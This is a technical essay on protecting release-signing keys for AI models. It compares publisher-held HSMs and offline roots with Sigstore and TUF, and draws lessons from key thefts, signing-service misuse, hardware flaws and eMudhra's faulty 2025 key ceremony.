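These results make a good case against asking thousands of volunteers to look after PGP keys, but they are weaker evidence against lasting keys in general. Docker Content Trust, the only method without failures, also used lasting keys, though a service managed them and the tool blocked uploads of bad signatures, so the researchers could check only whether a signature existed. Schorlemmer and colleagues credit the dedicated tool for the quality of the signatures, and they didn't measure Sigstore. A company with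 an offline root can avoid the missing-key problem because its users already have the one public key they need. It could still let a certificate expire, but it has only a handful to track and can pay someone to do it.

The registries have since moved towards keyless signing. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm, the main JavaScript registry, adopted Sigstore-based signatures in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024. Santos-Grueiro found that by September 2026, 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages had at least one release with a keyless signature. The samples favour packages that release often, and the percentages are of packages rather than files, but the difference from PyPI's 0.2% is still large. Many people who would never have managed a key will sign if their build system does it for them. Small groups that publish models on Hugging Face might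 need that much encouragement to sign, but a large AI company doesn't.

### The lasting keys behind Sigstore

Defenders of owned hardware reply that a lasting key still exists, but someone else holds it. Fulcio signs certificates with a key that lasts for years, and Rekor signs its log with another. A thief with Fulcio's key could issue certificates in the name of anyone who uses Sigstore, whereas control of one publisher's online signer only lets a thief impersonate that publisher. However, users' programs expect each certificate to appear in a public log, so the thief would leave a trace unless they had also stolen that log's key.

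Before a user's program can check anything, it needs Fulcio's certificate and Rekor's public key, and it has to find out when Sigstore replaces them. Sigstore distributes this information through The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for delivering software updates safely (Petrov, 2026). TUF's security guide warns that if a system depends on one key, whoever steals it can compromise every user, whether the owner kept it online or offline. The guide recommends dividing the work among several roles and requiring more than one signature for the important ones.

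*Deep Dive TUF* (Cappos and Kuppusamy, 2018) describes the main roles. The table also shows who fills each one at Sigstore. Under Sigstore's root ceremony playbook, five people each get a hardware token, and the default threshold is three.

| Role | What it signs | Who signs at Sigstore | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role, including its own | Three of five token holders | With three tokens, replace every key |
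| Targets | The hashes of the files that users need, such as the one with Fulcio's certificate | Three of five token holders | With three tokens, have users trust a false Fulcio |
| Snapshot | A list of the versions that belong together | An online key | With the timestamp key too, show users an outdated or mismatched set |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed notice of whether anything is new | An online key | Hide updates until the existing files expire |

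The online keys have to sign often, so people with tokens can't do the signing. A thief who gets both online keys can delay bad news, such as the withdrawal of a compromised Rekor key, but can't add a false key to the list.

IANA's officers jointly unlock one HSM that holds one key, whereas each of Sigstore's holders has a complete key and makes a separate signature. The user's program counts the valid signatures and rejects the file if there are fewer than three. Nobody has to trust an HSM's software to enforce the quorum, and nobody needs an encrypted backup, since the holders can replace a lost token by signing a new list. However, every user's program must be able to count signatures, so a program that accepts one signature from one root, as an ordinary certificate check does, can't use this arrangement.

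### Replacing a compromised online key

Sigstore's test version of its root keeps its online keys in Google's cloud KMS. If an intruder stole the credential for the timestamp key, a maintainer following the test root's instructions would create a new key in the KMS and run a command that proposes it as the replacement. The proposal would start a "root signing event", in which the token holders sign a new version of the root file that lists the new key and omits the old one.

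The next time a user's program looks for updates, it downloads the new root file and checks it against the one it already has. It requires signatures from enough of the keys in the old list and enough of those in the new list. If the new file passes, the program stops accepting the stolen key, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

Sigstore can replace Fulcio's certificate in a similar way, by having the token holders sign a new targets file. TUF also limits how long disconnected users keep trusting a revoked certificate, because its files expire and a program that can't get fresh ones eventually reports an error. But a thief who gets three tokens can also sign a new root file. Sigstore would then have to send every user a new root by some other route, as a publisher would after losing its offline root.

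### Sigstore's own ceremony

With keyless signing, the publisher doesn't need to hold a key ceremony because other people do so. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) described the plan for the first such ceremony. Sigstore chose five key holders from different companies and regions. They would create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream and publish the public keys on GitHub, where viewers could check them. All five would sign the first root file.

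Later ceremonies haven't always gone smoothly. The instructions in Sigstore's *root signing* divide a ceremony into rounds, from adding keys to publishing the result, and set aside a folder for "defunct" ceremonies that produced invalid files. Kukkonen (2024), in *Rewriting root signing a deep dive into Sigstore trust root delivery*, mentions several incidents in which the published root was incompatible with users' software. Sigstore replaced its root signing tools that year. A publisher that relies on Sigstore avoids this work, but its users still depend on Sigstore's volunteers to do it well.

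### Who holds the root

Both sides want everyday signing keys to be easy to replace, and put above them a rarely used root key that no one person can use alone. They disagree about who should hold the root key.

Advocates of Sigstore are content to leave its root with five outsiders who work in public, at no cost to the publisher, and don't answer to the publisher's management. Defenders of a publisher's own root object that the publisher has no say in who those five people are. The publisher would also have to wait for them to repair Sigstore's root if it failed.

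A publisher can use TUF with its own custodians, so TUF doesn't settle the argument. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* describes software for this. In its example, an organisation creates five offline root keys and chooses how many it will need after the setup ceremony, where all five holders must use theirs. A single online key does the everyday signing. Even a company that runs a private copy of Sigstore has to create its own root keys, and Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* describes a ceremony for this with hardware tokens.

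## Whether hardware stops the attacks that have happened

An attacker who wants to release a file in a publisher's name can steal the signing key or get the publisher's own signing system to sign the file.

Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* argues that HSMs do little to prevent the misuse of keys, partly because companies seldom change the logins to them. An intruder who copies a login can request signatures later from anywhere with a network path to the device.

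Companies have reported enough incidents of both kinds to test this argument. None of the incidents below involved a model's release key, but software and firmware vendors store keys and request signatures much as a model publisher would.

### Keys copied from ordinary storage

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and began publishing stolen data, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft makes an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015 to keep old hardware working. Within days, other people had used the keys to sign hacking tools. In its statement, NVIDIA confirmed that the intruder had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information, but didn't say how it had stored the keys. The keys were among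 the stolen files, so at least one copy must have been outside any HSM.

If the keys had existed only in an HSM, Lapsus$ could not have published them. NVIDIA could also have destroyed them when the certificates expired. A model publisher that replaces its online signer every year will accumulate old keys, and it should destroy them too, since some users' programs may not check expiry dates properly.

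The PC maker MSI lost more in 2023. A ransomware group published files from its network. In them, the firmware security company Binarly found the private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, as well as Intel Boot Guard keys that affected 116 products. Boot Guard is a processor feature that checks the first firmware a PC runs when it starts. The PC maker permanently burns a hash of its top key into the chipset, so MSI could not withdraw that key from machines it had already sold. After the break-in, MSI sensibly told customers to get firmware only from its own website, but this meant relying on the website instead of the signature.

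Boot Guard has two levels of keys, much like an offline root and a signer, and the leaked files contained keys from both levels. A hierarchy limits the damage from a theft only if the publisher keeps the top key somewhere the thief can't reach.

Attackers could get the key behind PKfail, a problem Binarly disclosed in July 2024, without breaking in anywhere. It was a platform key, the top key of Secure Boot on a PC. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to PC makers, included it with its software as a test key and labelled it "DO NOT TRUST", expecting each manufacturer to replace it. Many didn't, and hundreds of models from companies such as Acer, Dell and Supermicro went on sale with the test key. In late 2022 somebody posted the private half on GitHub in a file with a four-character password. An attacker who has the private half and administrator rights on an affected machine can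 get around Secure Boot.

Owning an HSM would not by itself have prevented this mistake, because the manufacturer would still have had to generate its own platform key for the HSM to protect. An automatic search for the label, or one person reading the certificate before release, would have caught it.

Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, will destroy 18,835 of them after a theft. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in a third-party monitoring tool on Keystone's website and obtained the key that its devices use to prove they are genuine. To check a device, its owner scans a code from Keystone's website, and the device decrypts the code with this key and shows the result. Anyone who has the key can build a counterfeit that passes the check. The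 key doesn't sign anything, but users rely on it, as they do on a release key, to confirm who made the product.

The factory writes the key into memory that accepts data only once, so Keystone can't change it in existing devices. Keystone will destroy 18,835 unsold devices and put a new key in all new ones. It has reported no counterfeits. It tells owners that a device delivered before 20 October 2026, the day Keystone found and blocked the intruder, is genuine if it passes the check. That advice assumes nobody had made a counterfeit before then, and Keystone hasn't said when the attacker first got in.

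Keystone also hasn't said where it stored the key. If the key was in a file or database that the website could read, an HSM would probably have stopped this attacker from copying it. But every device that uses the old key holds a copy, so an attacker could buy a device and try to extract the key. A signature scheme avoids this weakness because users' machines need only the public key.

### Signatures obtained without the key

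Adobe's signing key was in an HSM when attackers got two malicious programs signed with it in 2012. One extracted passwords from Windows, and the other was a filter for web servers. Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, believed that the attackers had first broken into a different Adobe computer and then moved to a build server. In a statement reprinted by SiliconANGLE (2012), Arkin wrote that they requested signatures there "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software". InternetNews' *Adobe Clamps Down on Code Signing Security* adds that the build server did not meet Adobe's configuration standards.

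Adobe spokesperson Wiebke Lips told SecurityWeek that the certificates had "definitely not" been stolen. Lips said that Adobe kept the private keys in HSMs at physically secure facilities, and that its investigation had confirmed that nobody extracted the one in question. Paganini (2012), in *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?*, wrote that criminals had stolen Adobe's certificates. News reports often describe misuse as theft, which makes it hard to count real thefts from headlines.

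The HSM did make the attack easier to stop, because the attackers could get no more signatures once Adobe took its signing service down. Adobe still had to deal with the existing signatures. According to Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012), it revoked the certificate on 4 October for all code signed after 10 July and issued updates with a new certificate. Administrators had a week's notice.

Revocation had little effect on the malicious programs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* noted Adobe's finding that the programs still ran on a Windows computer set to distrust the certificate. By default, at least in Windows XP, the system didn't check a program's signature when someone started it. Few people seem to have been exposed. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012) reported that the security company F-Secure had seen none of the signed files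 among its customers.

Adobe already had the hardware, so it added human approval. Arkin announced that, in the company's interim signing service, a person would check offline that each file was Adobe software.

The hardware's role in Red Hat's 2008 incident is harder to establish. Red Hat's *RHSA-2008:0855* (2008) told customers that an intruder "was able to sign a small number of OpenSSH packages" for RHEL 4 and RHEL 5. OpenSSH is the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Tenable's *CVE-2008-3844* says the packages contained a Trojan horse and that, as of 27 August 2008, nobody knew of any copies in circulation. Red Hat was confident that its own update service had not delivered them.

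Red Hat didn't mention an HSM in its advisory, or say how the intruder got the signatures or whether anyone had copied a key. Cox had written in 2007 that RHEL 5 would use the new key, stored in an HSM, while products for older versions would keep using the 1999 key, stored on a hard disk. The intruder therefore probably got the RHEL 5 packages signed through the HSM, but may have had the RHEL 4 packages signed with a key in a file.

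Red Hat may have moved the old key into hardware before the attack. When it later introduced the RHEL 6 key, it wrote that an HSM protected the new key "as we've done with previous keys", but didn't say which ones. Red Hat still lists the 1999 key and the RHEL 5 key, and marks neither as revoked. It evidently decided that the intruder had not copied either key, but it has not published the evidence.

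Because Red Hat kept the keys, customers' computers would have continued to accept the intruder's packages. Revoking the keys would have prevented this but caused a larger problem, because every genuine package signed with them would have failed verification too. Red Hat instead released newer versions of OpenSSH and published a program that searched a computer for the bad packages. The program, described in Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008), only helped customers who ran it.

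That same month, an intruder broke into Fedora, which kept its signing key in a passphrase-protected file. According to *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion* (Frields, 2009), the intruder got in with an administrator's login key, which had no passphrase, and at 22:31 on 12 August installed a modified version of the packaging software that could capture the signing passphrase. A scheduled job failed about 20 minutes later and alerted the administrators. The last person to sign packages had done so almost a day earlier, so Fedora concluded that the intruder never got the passphrase.

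Fedora replaced the key anyway, because the intruder had been on a system where the key was present. With an HSM, Fedora could have changed the logins and kept the key. Computerworld noted the opposite concern about Red Hat, whose signing system seemed to have signed the modified packages readily. Fedora's key was nearly stolen, but Fedora had no automatic service that would sign a package for anyone with the right access.

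### HashiCorp from 2021 to 2023

HashiCorp, which IBM owns, makes tools that many companies use to run their computer systems. Terraform sets up servers and cloud services, and Vault stores passwords and keys. HashiCorp has responded to three security incidents in the build systems it uses and published a bulletin about each.

The 2021 incident began at Codecov, whose software measures how much of a program its tests cover. An intruder altered a Codecov script that customers ran during their builds so that it could send the build system's environment variables to an outside server. One of HashiCorp's variables contained the private key it used to sign its release hashes. HashiCorp acknowledged the exposure in *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) and said it had found no sign that anyone had used the key.

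The altered script was in use from 31 January to 1 April, and HashiCorp revoked the key by 22 April, so someone could have had a working copy of a trusted release key for up to 81 days. HashiCorp re-signed most of its existing releases and had to publish new versions of Terraform, because the program automatically checks its plug-ins against a built-in public key. HashiCorp's separate keys for Windows, macOS and Linux packages were unaffected. An HSM would have prevented this exposure, since the build system would have held a login instead of the key.

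HashiCorp changed how it signs releases afterwards. Its *HCSEC-2022-11* (2022) describes a primary key with separate subkeys that sign releases. When one subkey expired in 2022, HashiCorp switched to another it had generated in advance, and customers kept using the same public key file. HashiCorp hasn't said whether it keeps the primary key offline, but if it does, this works much like an offline root with online signers. If both existing subkeys leaked, however, customers would need an updated file to recognise a new subkey.

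In January 2023 the build service CircleCI told its customers to replace every secret they had stored there. One customer, HashiCorp, had no evidence of theft but replaced three signing keys as a precaution. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) explains that it revoked the Windows key the next day because Windows programs with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation would keep working. Timestamps didn't help on Apple computers, where revoking the certificate would stop all of HashiCorp's existing Mac software the next time anyone opened it, so the company waited about 90 days while customers downloaded new copies. Anyone who had copied the key could have used it during that time, though HashiCorp promised to revoke it early if it saw any misuse.

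### HashiCorp in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, attackers used two of HashiCorp's automated GitHub accounts to collect secrets from its build system. Singh (2026) reconstructed the attack from public logs in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*. Over about six hours, the attackers used the accounts to add new branches (separate lines of development) to 12 code repositories, and they deleted the branches within minutes. Both accounts had permission to add branches, and the build system would run a job from a new branch with access to the repository's stored secrets. The attackers never changed the main version of any program, so the rules protecting it didn't stop them.

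HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), published two days later, confirms much less than outside researchers have reported. HashiCorp says it found potentially malicious activity in its build systems and is investigating possible access to the credentials for building, signing and distributing software. It is replacing the affected credentials and restricting new releases, and it has found no evidence that anyone tampered with releases already published. HashiCorp hasn't confirmed that the attackers took a signing key, and it doesn't mention HSMs.

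The security firm Aikido, which first reported the attack, believes that the attackers took credentials from at least six repositories. In *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, the firm infers that these "appear to include HashiCorp's release keys" and the credentials for Signore, HashiCorp's signing service. It also lists a token for the Terraform Registry, from which users download plug-ins. Singh's account supports part of this. In the repository for Terraform's Google plug-in, the attackers' jobs wrote all three kinds of secret into files that the attackers could then download. For four other repositories, the logs show that the attackers' server acknowledged receipt.

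The secrets called "release keys" could be either private signing keys or passwords that let a build job upload files to HashiCorp's download site.

Neither HashiCorp nor the researchers have established whether the attackers copied a signing key. If Signore keeps its keys in an HSM, the attackers could have requested signatures but not copied a key, and HashiCorp could end the danger by changing the credentials. If the attackers have a copy of a signing key, HashiCorp must also get every customer to stop trusting that key.

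Some of HashiCorp's other defences worked. Otto (2026) reports in *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems* that the company's internal secrets server refused connections from GitHub's machines, and that Amazon rejected the attackers' attempts to use HashiCorp's cloud roles. GitHub also held some of the jobs as suspicious. Aikido's Oliver Smith told Otto that the attackers had probably got in earlier by some other route and continued beyond GitHub. By 8 December HashiCorp had not announced that it had finished replacing its credentials.

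Human approval could have blocked this attack at two points. GitHub lets a repository's owner withhold secrets from a job until a named person approves it, so the attackers' jobs would have had to wait for approval. A signing service can also require a person to approve each release, so that a stolen Signore credential alone would not be enough to get a signature.

Signing without a lasting key would have left nothing for the attackers to copy, but they could still have misused the build system's identity. Their jobs were already requesting identity tokens from GitHub, which Sigstore accepts as proof of who is signing. The resulting certificate would have named the attackers' branch and, in most cases, their own workflow file. Users would have rejected the signature if they checked those details, but not if they checked only the repository.

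HashiCorp advised customers to use Terraform's lock file, which records the hashes of the plug-ins they already use. A plug-in with a different hash fails the check even if its signature is valid. Model users can protect themselves the same way by recording the hash of each model they have tested.

### Published flaws in the hardware

Researchers have also found ways to get keys out of secure hardware. Three well-known flaws required very different kinds of access.

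ROCA, an attack that a team led by researchers at Masaryk University published in 2017, required no access to the device. A software library in Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. Manufacturers issued updates or replaced devices, but owners also had to replace the weak keys. Estonia suspended the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards. Elliptic-curve keys, the only kind that the OMS tool accepts from an HSM, were not affected.

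In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, who worked for the wallet maker Ledger, demonstrated an attack on a full-sized HSM of a kind that banks and cloud providers use. An attacker who could send commands to the device, even without logging in, could take control of it and extract every key. They also found a flaw that let them install altered firmware, which would survive later updates. They reported the problems to the manufacturer, which released fixes. A publisher can make such an attack harder by letting only one small signing service communicate with its HSM, and harder still by keeping its root HSM in a safe.

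EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published in 2024, requires physical possession. While an Infineon chip computes an ECDSA signature, its electromagnetic emissions reveal information about the random number $k$. With $k$ and one signature, the attacker can rearrange the signing formula to get the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n$$

Roche had to open the device and used about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw affected older YubiKeys and older versions of the YubiHSM 2, the model that CalyxOS uses. Yubico replaced the faulty code in new devices but can't update the firmware in those it has already sold. A publisher with an affected device can keep it locked up and check its seals, or buy a new one and move or replace the key.

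The chips affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK had both passed security certification, and the EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. Certification is useful evidence about a device, but it can miss flaws, so a publisher that expects to use one key for ten years also needs a way to replace that key.

### Thefts that nobody reports

No company in these incidents has reported that an attacker copied a release key out of a well-run HSM. This is weaker evidence for the hardware than it seems, because the list would look similar if most publishers kept their keys in files.

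Suppose that nine in ten release keys are in ordinary storage and that HSMs offer no protection whatsoever. The incidents above include four keys that were certainly in ordinary storage: those of NVIDIA, MSI and HashiCorp, and the PKfail test key. If attackers had picked four keys at random, the chance that all four came from ordinary storage would be

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If half of all keys were in HSMs, the chance would be only about 6%, and the list would be much better evidence. Nobody has published a count of how many publishers use HSMs.

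Thefts from HSMs may also be less likely to become public. The NVIDIA and MSI thefts became known because extortionists published the keys, and the PKfail leak because someone had put the key on GitHub. An intelligence agency that extracted a key from an HSM would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use the key rarely. Even misuse can go unnoticed for a while. Adobe found out only after it received copies of the signed programs, and it chose a revocation date more than two months before its announcement.

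A publisher can look for key theft by comparing the signed files it finds in circulation with its record of every signature. A valid signature with no matching record suggests someone has a copy of the key or has tampered with the record. The comparison can't reveal a file the attacker has sent to only one victim.

The better argument for HSMs is that in the known thefts, attackers copied a file or an environment variable, and a key that exists only inside an HSM is in neither. The table applies this reasoning to each attack and exposed key. It omits operators' own errors, such as the one at the certificate authority eMudhra.

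| Incident | What the attacker obtained | Would an HSM have helped? | Would an offline root have helped? | Would human approval have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, 2008 | Signatures on a few OpenSSH packages | Probably not; the RHEL 5 key was in one | Somewhat, by making the signing keys easier to replace | Probably, if a second person checked the packages |
| Fedora, 2008 | Access to a system that held the key, with no sign of copying | Yes, Fedora could have kept its key | Somewhat, by making the key easier to replace | No |
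| Adobe, 2012 | Signatures on two malicious programs | No, the key was in one | No, a higher authority had already certified the key | Yes, if the approver checked the files |
| HashiCorp, 2021 | Possibly a copy of the release key | Yes | Yes, customers could have kept the same trusted key | No |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Private keys for two expired certificates | Yes, and so would destroying the keys | No, Windows accepted the expired certificates | No |
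| MSI, 2023 | Firmware and Boot Guard keys | Yes | Only if MSI had stored the top key separately | No |
| PKfail, 2024 | A public copy of a test key | Only if manufacturers had generated their own keys | No | Yes, a reviewer could have seen the label |
| Keystone, 2026 | The device-verification key | Probably, against the website break-in | No, existing devices can't accept a new key | No |
| HashiCorp, 2026 | Apparently release keys and signing-service credentials | Only against copying a signing key | Somewhat, by making a signing key easier to replace | Yes, before releasing secrets or signing |

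## Whether publishers can run the hardware and ceremonies without error, and at what cost

A publisher's own mistakes can ruin a release key. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, ruined eight of its signing keys at a key ceremony in April 2025. Nobody noticed for almost 18 months, although the company used HSMs and went through two rounds of audits in that time. Smaller organisations have had less serious problems with locked devices, dead card readers, missing passwords and incompatible software. Together, these cases show where mistakes happen and how much staff time a publisher should plan for.

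### eMudhra's ceremony of 30 April 2025

eMudhra held the ceremony to create 16 keys for intermediate certificate authorities that issue certificates for websites and software. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) summarises the incident report that the company filed on Mozilla's bug tracker in November 2026. Staff generated the keys on HSMs made by Utimaco, but they planned to use them on HSMs from another manufacturer, Crypto4A, in the United States and Europe. Some customers required their data to stay in a particular region, according to the company's comments quoted by Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*.

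HSMs from different manufacturers offer only limited ways to exchange keys, so eMudhra's operations team wrote its own Python script to wrap each key for transport and unwrap it afterwards. At the ceremony, they practised wrapping, unwrapping and re-importing each new key. They also switched off the Utimaco device's FIPS mode, the restricted setting to which its certification applies, under an exception approved for the day.

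The script then read each private key out of the HSM into the ceremony computer's memory and built a second key from that copy. Eight of the keys were for ECDSA on the P-384 curve, whose private keys are 48 bytes long, but one faulty line in the script kept only the first byte of each. The other eight were RSA keys, which the script copied in full.

eMudhra now had two keys for each authority, under almost identical labels. For the eight ECDSA authorities, one key was sound and the other was a number below 256. Staff picked the weak ones when they prepared the certificate requests, and eMudhra's root signed them. They also sent the requests to Sectigo, another certificate authority, for a second certification.

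### Why the signatures still verified

ECDSA works with a tiny private key exactly as it does with a huge one. Putting $Q = dG$ and the formula for $s$ into the verifier's calculation gives

$$\frac{z}{s}G + \frac{r}{s}Q = \frac{z + rd}{s}\,G = kG$$

and compares the horizontal coordinate of the result with $r$. The equation holds for every $d$ from 1 to $n - 1$. One of eMudhra's private keys was the number 4, so its public key was $4G$, and every signature it made was valid.

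The standard check on a certificate request also fails to detect a guessable private key. The applicant signs the request with the new private key to prove possession of it, and the signature is valid even if that key is the number 4. Software that checks the certificate's format doesn't catch the problem either, because the public key has the normal length and is on the right curve.

An attacker can calculate $G$, $2G$, $3G$ and so on until one of them matches the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. The best known attacks on a proper P-384 key take about $2^{192}$ steps. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered all eight private keys, which ranged from 4 to 237, from the public certificates.

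A good random generator would produce a P-384 private key below 256 about once in $10^{113}$ attempts. A publisher that tests its new public key against the first few thousand multiples of $G$ therefore has practically no chance of rejecting a sound key, and the test takes less than a second on a laptop.

### The warning in June 2025

eMudhra had a good chance to find the fault five weeks after the ceremony. A certificate authority regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published the first such lists for six of the new authorities, and the signatures on all six were invalid. Sectigo noticed and sent an email on 3 June, which eMudhra's spam filter quarantined. Staff read a second message two days later and replaced the lists on 6 June.

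In its report at the time, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company blamed an "incorrect CA key configuration" in a manual process. Staff had signed the lists with keys that didn't match the certificates, so they signed them again with the matching keys, which were the weak ones. The mismatched keys were apparently the sound originals, and eMudhra stopped using them.

The investigators asked why staff had used the wrong key, but not why a second key for the same authority existed. To fix the problem, eMudhra automated the process and began checking every signature before publication, but signatures from a one-byte key pass that check. Mozilla closed the case as fixed.

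The certificates then went through two annual cycles of WebTrust, the audit scheme for certificate authorities, but nobody involved compared the keys or tested their strength. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes another missed chance to find them. Hanno develops badkeys, a program that looks for insecure public keys, and regularly runs it on every certificate authority's certificates. In November 2025 a contributor suggested adding elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Hanno already had a script that generated such keys for values up to 16, which would have caught eMudhra's private value of 4, but put off the change to look for a more elegant method. Someone else found the keys in October 2026 with a different tool.

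### What the mistake cost

eMudhra revoked the eight weak authorities on 18 October 2026, and in its public statement eMudhra put the delay at under 14 hours from the moment it confirmed the problem. The eight had issued no publicly trusted certificates to customers. That was little comfort, because anyone who had worked out a key could have issued a certificate for any website and impersonated it. Firefox, Apple and Chrome blocked the certificates, and within days eMudhra gave up its worldwide business in website certificates, as Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Mozilla also removed one of the company's roots from its software, according to the tracker entry Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), and iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust too.

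On 19 October eMudhra had written that its RSA keys took a different path through the script and were "therefore not impacted". By early November it had found that they went through the same step. The keys had not been shortened, but parts of each private key had been in the memory of an ordinary computer. eMudhra couldn't show from the computer's logs and files how the script had handled those parts, so it revoked those eight authorities as well. They had issued 195 certificates, 29 of them for eMudhra's own domains.

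The company took about three weeks to work out what its own script had done 18 months earlier. A publisher that archives the exact code, the full logs and an image of the ceremony computer's disk would be more likely to answer such a question in a day, although a disk image wouldn't show who had read the memory.

### Comparing the public keys

A comparison of public keys at the ceremony would have exposed all eight weak keys. When the HSM generates a key pair, the operator exports the public key, and two people write down its fingerprint. They do the same for the public key of each restored copy and for those in the certificate request and the finished certificate. All the fingerprints must match. At eMudhra, the first fingerprint would have come from a sound public key and the second from a different one, such as $4G$, so the participants could have stopped before the root signed anything.

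A faulty script might copy the public key correctly but damage the private key. To detect this, the operator can have the restored key sign a random message and check the signature with the public key written down at the start. CCAT's operators already record a root fingerprint on paper, and IANA announces one to its witnesses, so both would only need to repeat the check after every copy.

Neither test would have found the problem with the RSA keys, because those copies were accurate. To prevent it, someone had to object to the line in the script that took a private key out of the HSM, or leave the device in a mode that blocks this. eMudhra says its HSMs worked correctly throughout, which is probably true, but staff had switched off a protection for the day.

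Hochstein finds it ironic that two precautions led to the fault: storing keys in the region customers wanted for security, and testing the transfer. Hochstein concludes that any added requirement makes a system more complex and so brings new risks. Still, eMudhra could have tested the transfer safely with throwaway keys on a spare device, where the same faulty line would have done no harm. Instead, it used the real keys during the ceremony and left the results in the HSM next to the originals.

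A model publisher can avoid most of this by keeping its offline root key on HSMs from one manufacturer and backing it up with that manufacturer's own backup function. Online signing keys don't need to move at all, because the publisher can generate a separate key at each site and have the root certify each one.

### CalyxOS starts again

CalyxOS is a much smaller organisation than eMudhra and had to build nearly everything itself. It decided to generate new keys because unknown copies of its old key files might exist. It published its hardware criteria in November 2025. In February 2026, it described the finished design as a head start in "reviving CalyxOS", but still described signing with the new keys as a future step. Judging by those dates, the change of keys held up releases for at least three months.

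The CalyxOS team looked at Amazon's CloudHSM, full-sized devices from Thales and Entrust, Nitrokey's cheaper network HSM, and two USB-sized ones. The team writes that many options met its security requirements but were unavailable, too expensive, impossible to audit, or at odds with its commitment to open source. It chose the YubiHSM 2 because that let the team start quickly, and it planned from the outset how to move to something better.

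The device can't split its own wrapping key into shares. The manufacturer's setup program does this on the attached computer, which briefly holds the whole key in memory, as eMudhra's ceremony computer did with its RSA keys. CalyxOS designed its ceremony around this problem. Just before it, the team bought a laptop from a randomly chosen shop, so that nobody could have tampered with it in advance, and kept it offline from first boot. They checked the hash of the DVD holding the ceremony software by reading it aloud, and started the laptop from a USB stick, also bought at random, running the privacy-focused operating system Tails.

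They set up two HSMs, one for use and one as a backup, with separate logins for the signer, the administrator and the auditor. The scripts encrypted each login and each share of the wrapping key for the person who would hold it. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited all the scripts and instructions before the ceremony. eMudhra's script would have benefited from a similar audit.

CalyxOS found it harder to connect the HSM to the Android signing tools than to run the ceremony. One tool opened sessions with the HSM and never closed them, so the device ran out of sessions and stopped working. The tool also loaded the full list of keys each time it started, which was slow over the HSM's connection. A second tool was so buggy that the team replaced it. An older signature format needed one HSM operation for every file in an app, so the team turned it off. In all, CalyxOS lists nine changes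 it had to make to Android's source code.

A model publisher would have an easier time, because an Android release contains many separately signed parts, whereas the OMS tool makes one signature per model and already supports PKCS#11. CalyxOS's advice on the ceremony applies directly to model publishers, as does its choice to start with a simple system and a plan for moving off it. CalyxOS has also published its scripts, which other small teams can build on.

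### Lockouts, batteries and missing passwords

Pelis (2025), in *Care and Feeding of HSMs*, a conference talk by a security engineer at the camera company Verkada, recounts several everyday failures. An engineer took a $15,000 HSM along on vacation. A quorum locked itself out when somebody typed a PIN wrong three times, and the device erased all its keys. Someone overwrote a smart card, and nobody realised until months later, when the team needed it to recover an HSM that had reacted to tampering. Replacing a battery reminded Pelis of defusing a bomb. (HSMs often rely on a battery to power their tamper sensors while unplugged, and some erase their keys if it runs out.)

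A lockout after three wrong PINs is more likely than random typing errors would suggest, because a custodian who has misremembered the PIN will get it wrong every time. With typing errors alone, if people mistype a PIN 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, three errors in a row happen about eight times in a million. IANA avoids the problem of misremembered PINs by using a shared public PIN. Other publishers can have custodians test their cards and PINs on a spare device a week before each ceremony, which would also reveal an overwritten card in time to replace it.

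Fedora had a longer outage in April 2026. It keeps its Secure Boot keys on a smart card in a USB reader attached to one of its signing servers. The card stopped responding on 19 April, and the next day a new kernel version failed to build because the server couldn't sign it. According to the discussion *Signing problem with the latest rawhide kernels* (jcline, 2026), administrators first had to find somebody allowed to read the server's logs, and two of them didn't know who else had permission. The person who then got access to the logs didn't have the password to restart the signing program. A colleague restarted it, but neither that nor rebooting the machine helped.

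The administrators then asked the data centre's staff to unplug the card and plug it back in, but signing failed again afterwards. One administrator found no trace in the logs of anyone unplugging it, and suspected that the staff had gone to the wrong server.

Fedora had deliberately given few people access to these servers, which helps keep intruders out but slowed the repair. Fedora could still sign ordinary packages because they didn't depend on the card. A model publisher with a single release key would have been unable to sign anything. Such a publisher should record who can read the logs, who has each password and which physical device is which, and make sure at least two people can do every step.

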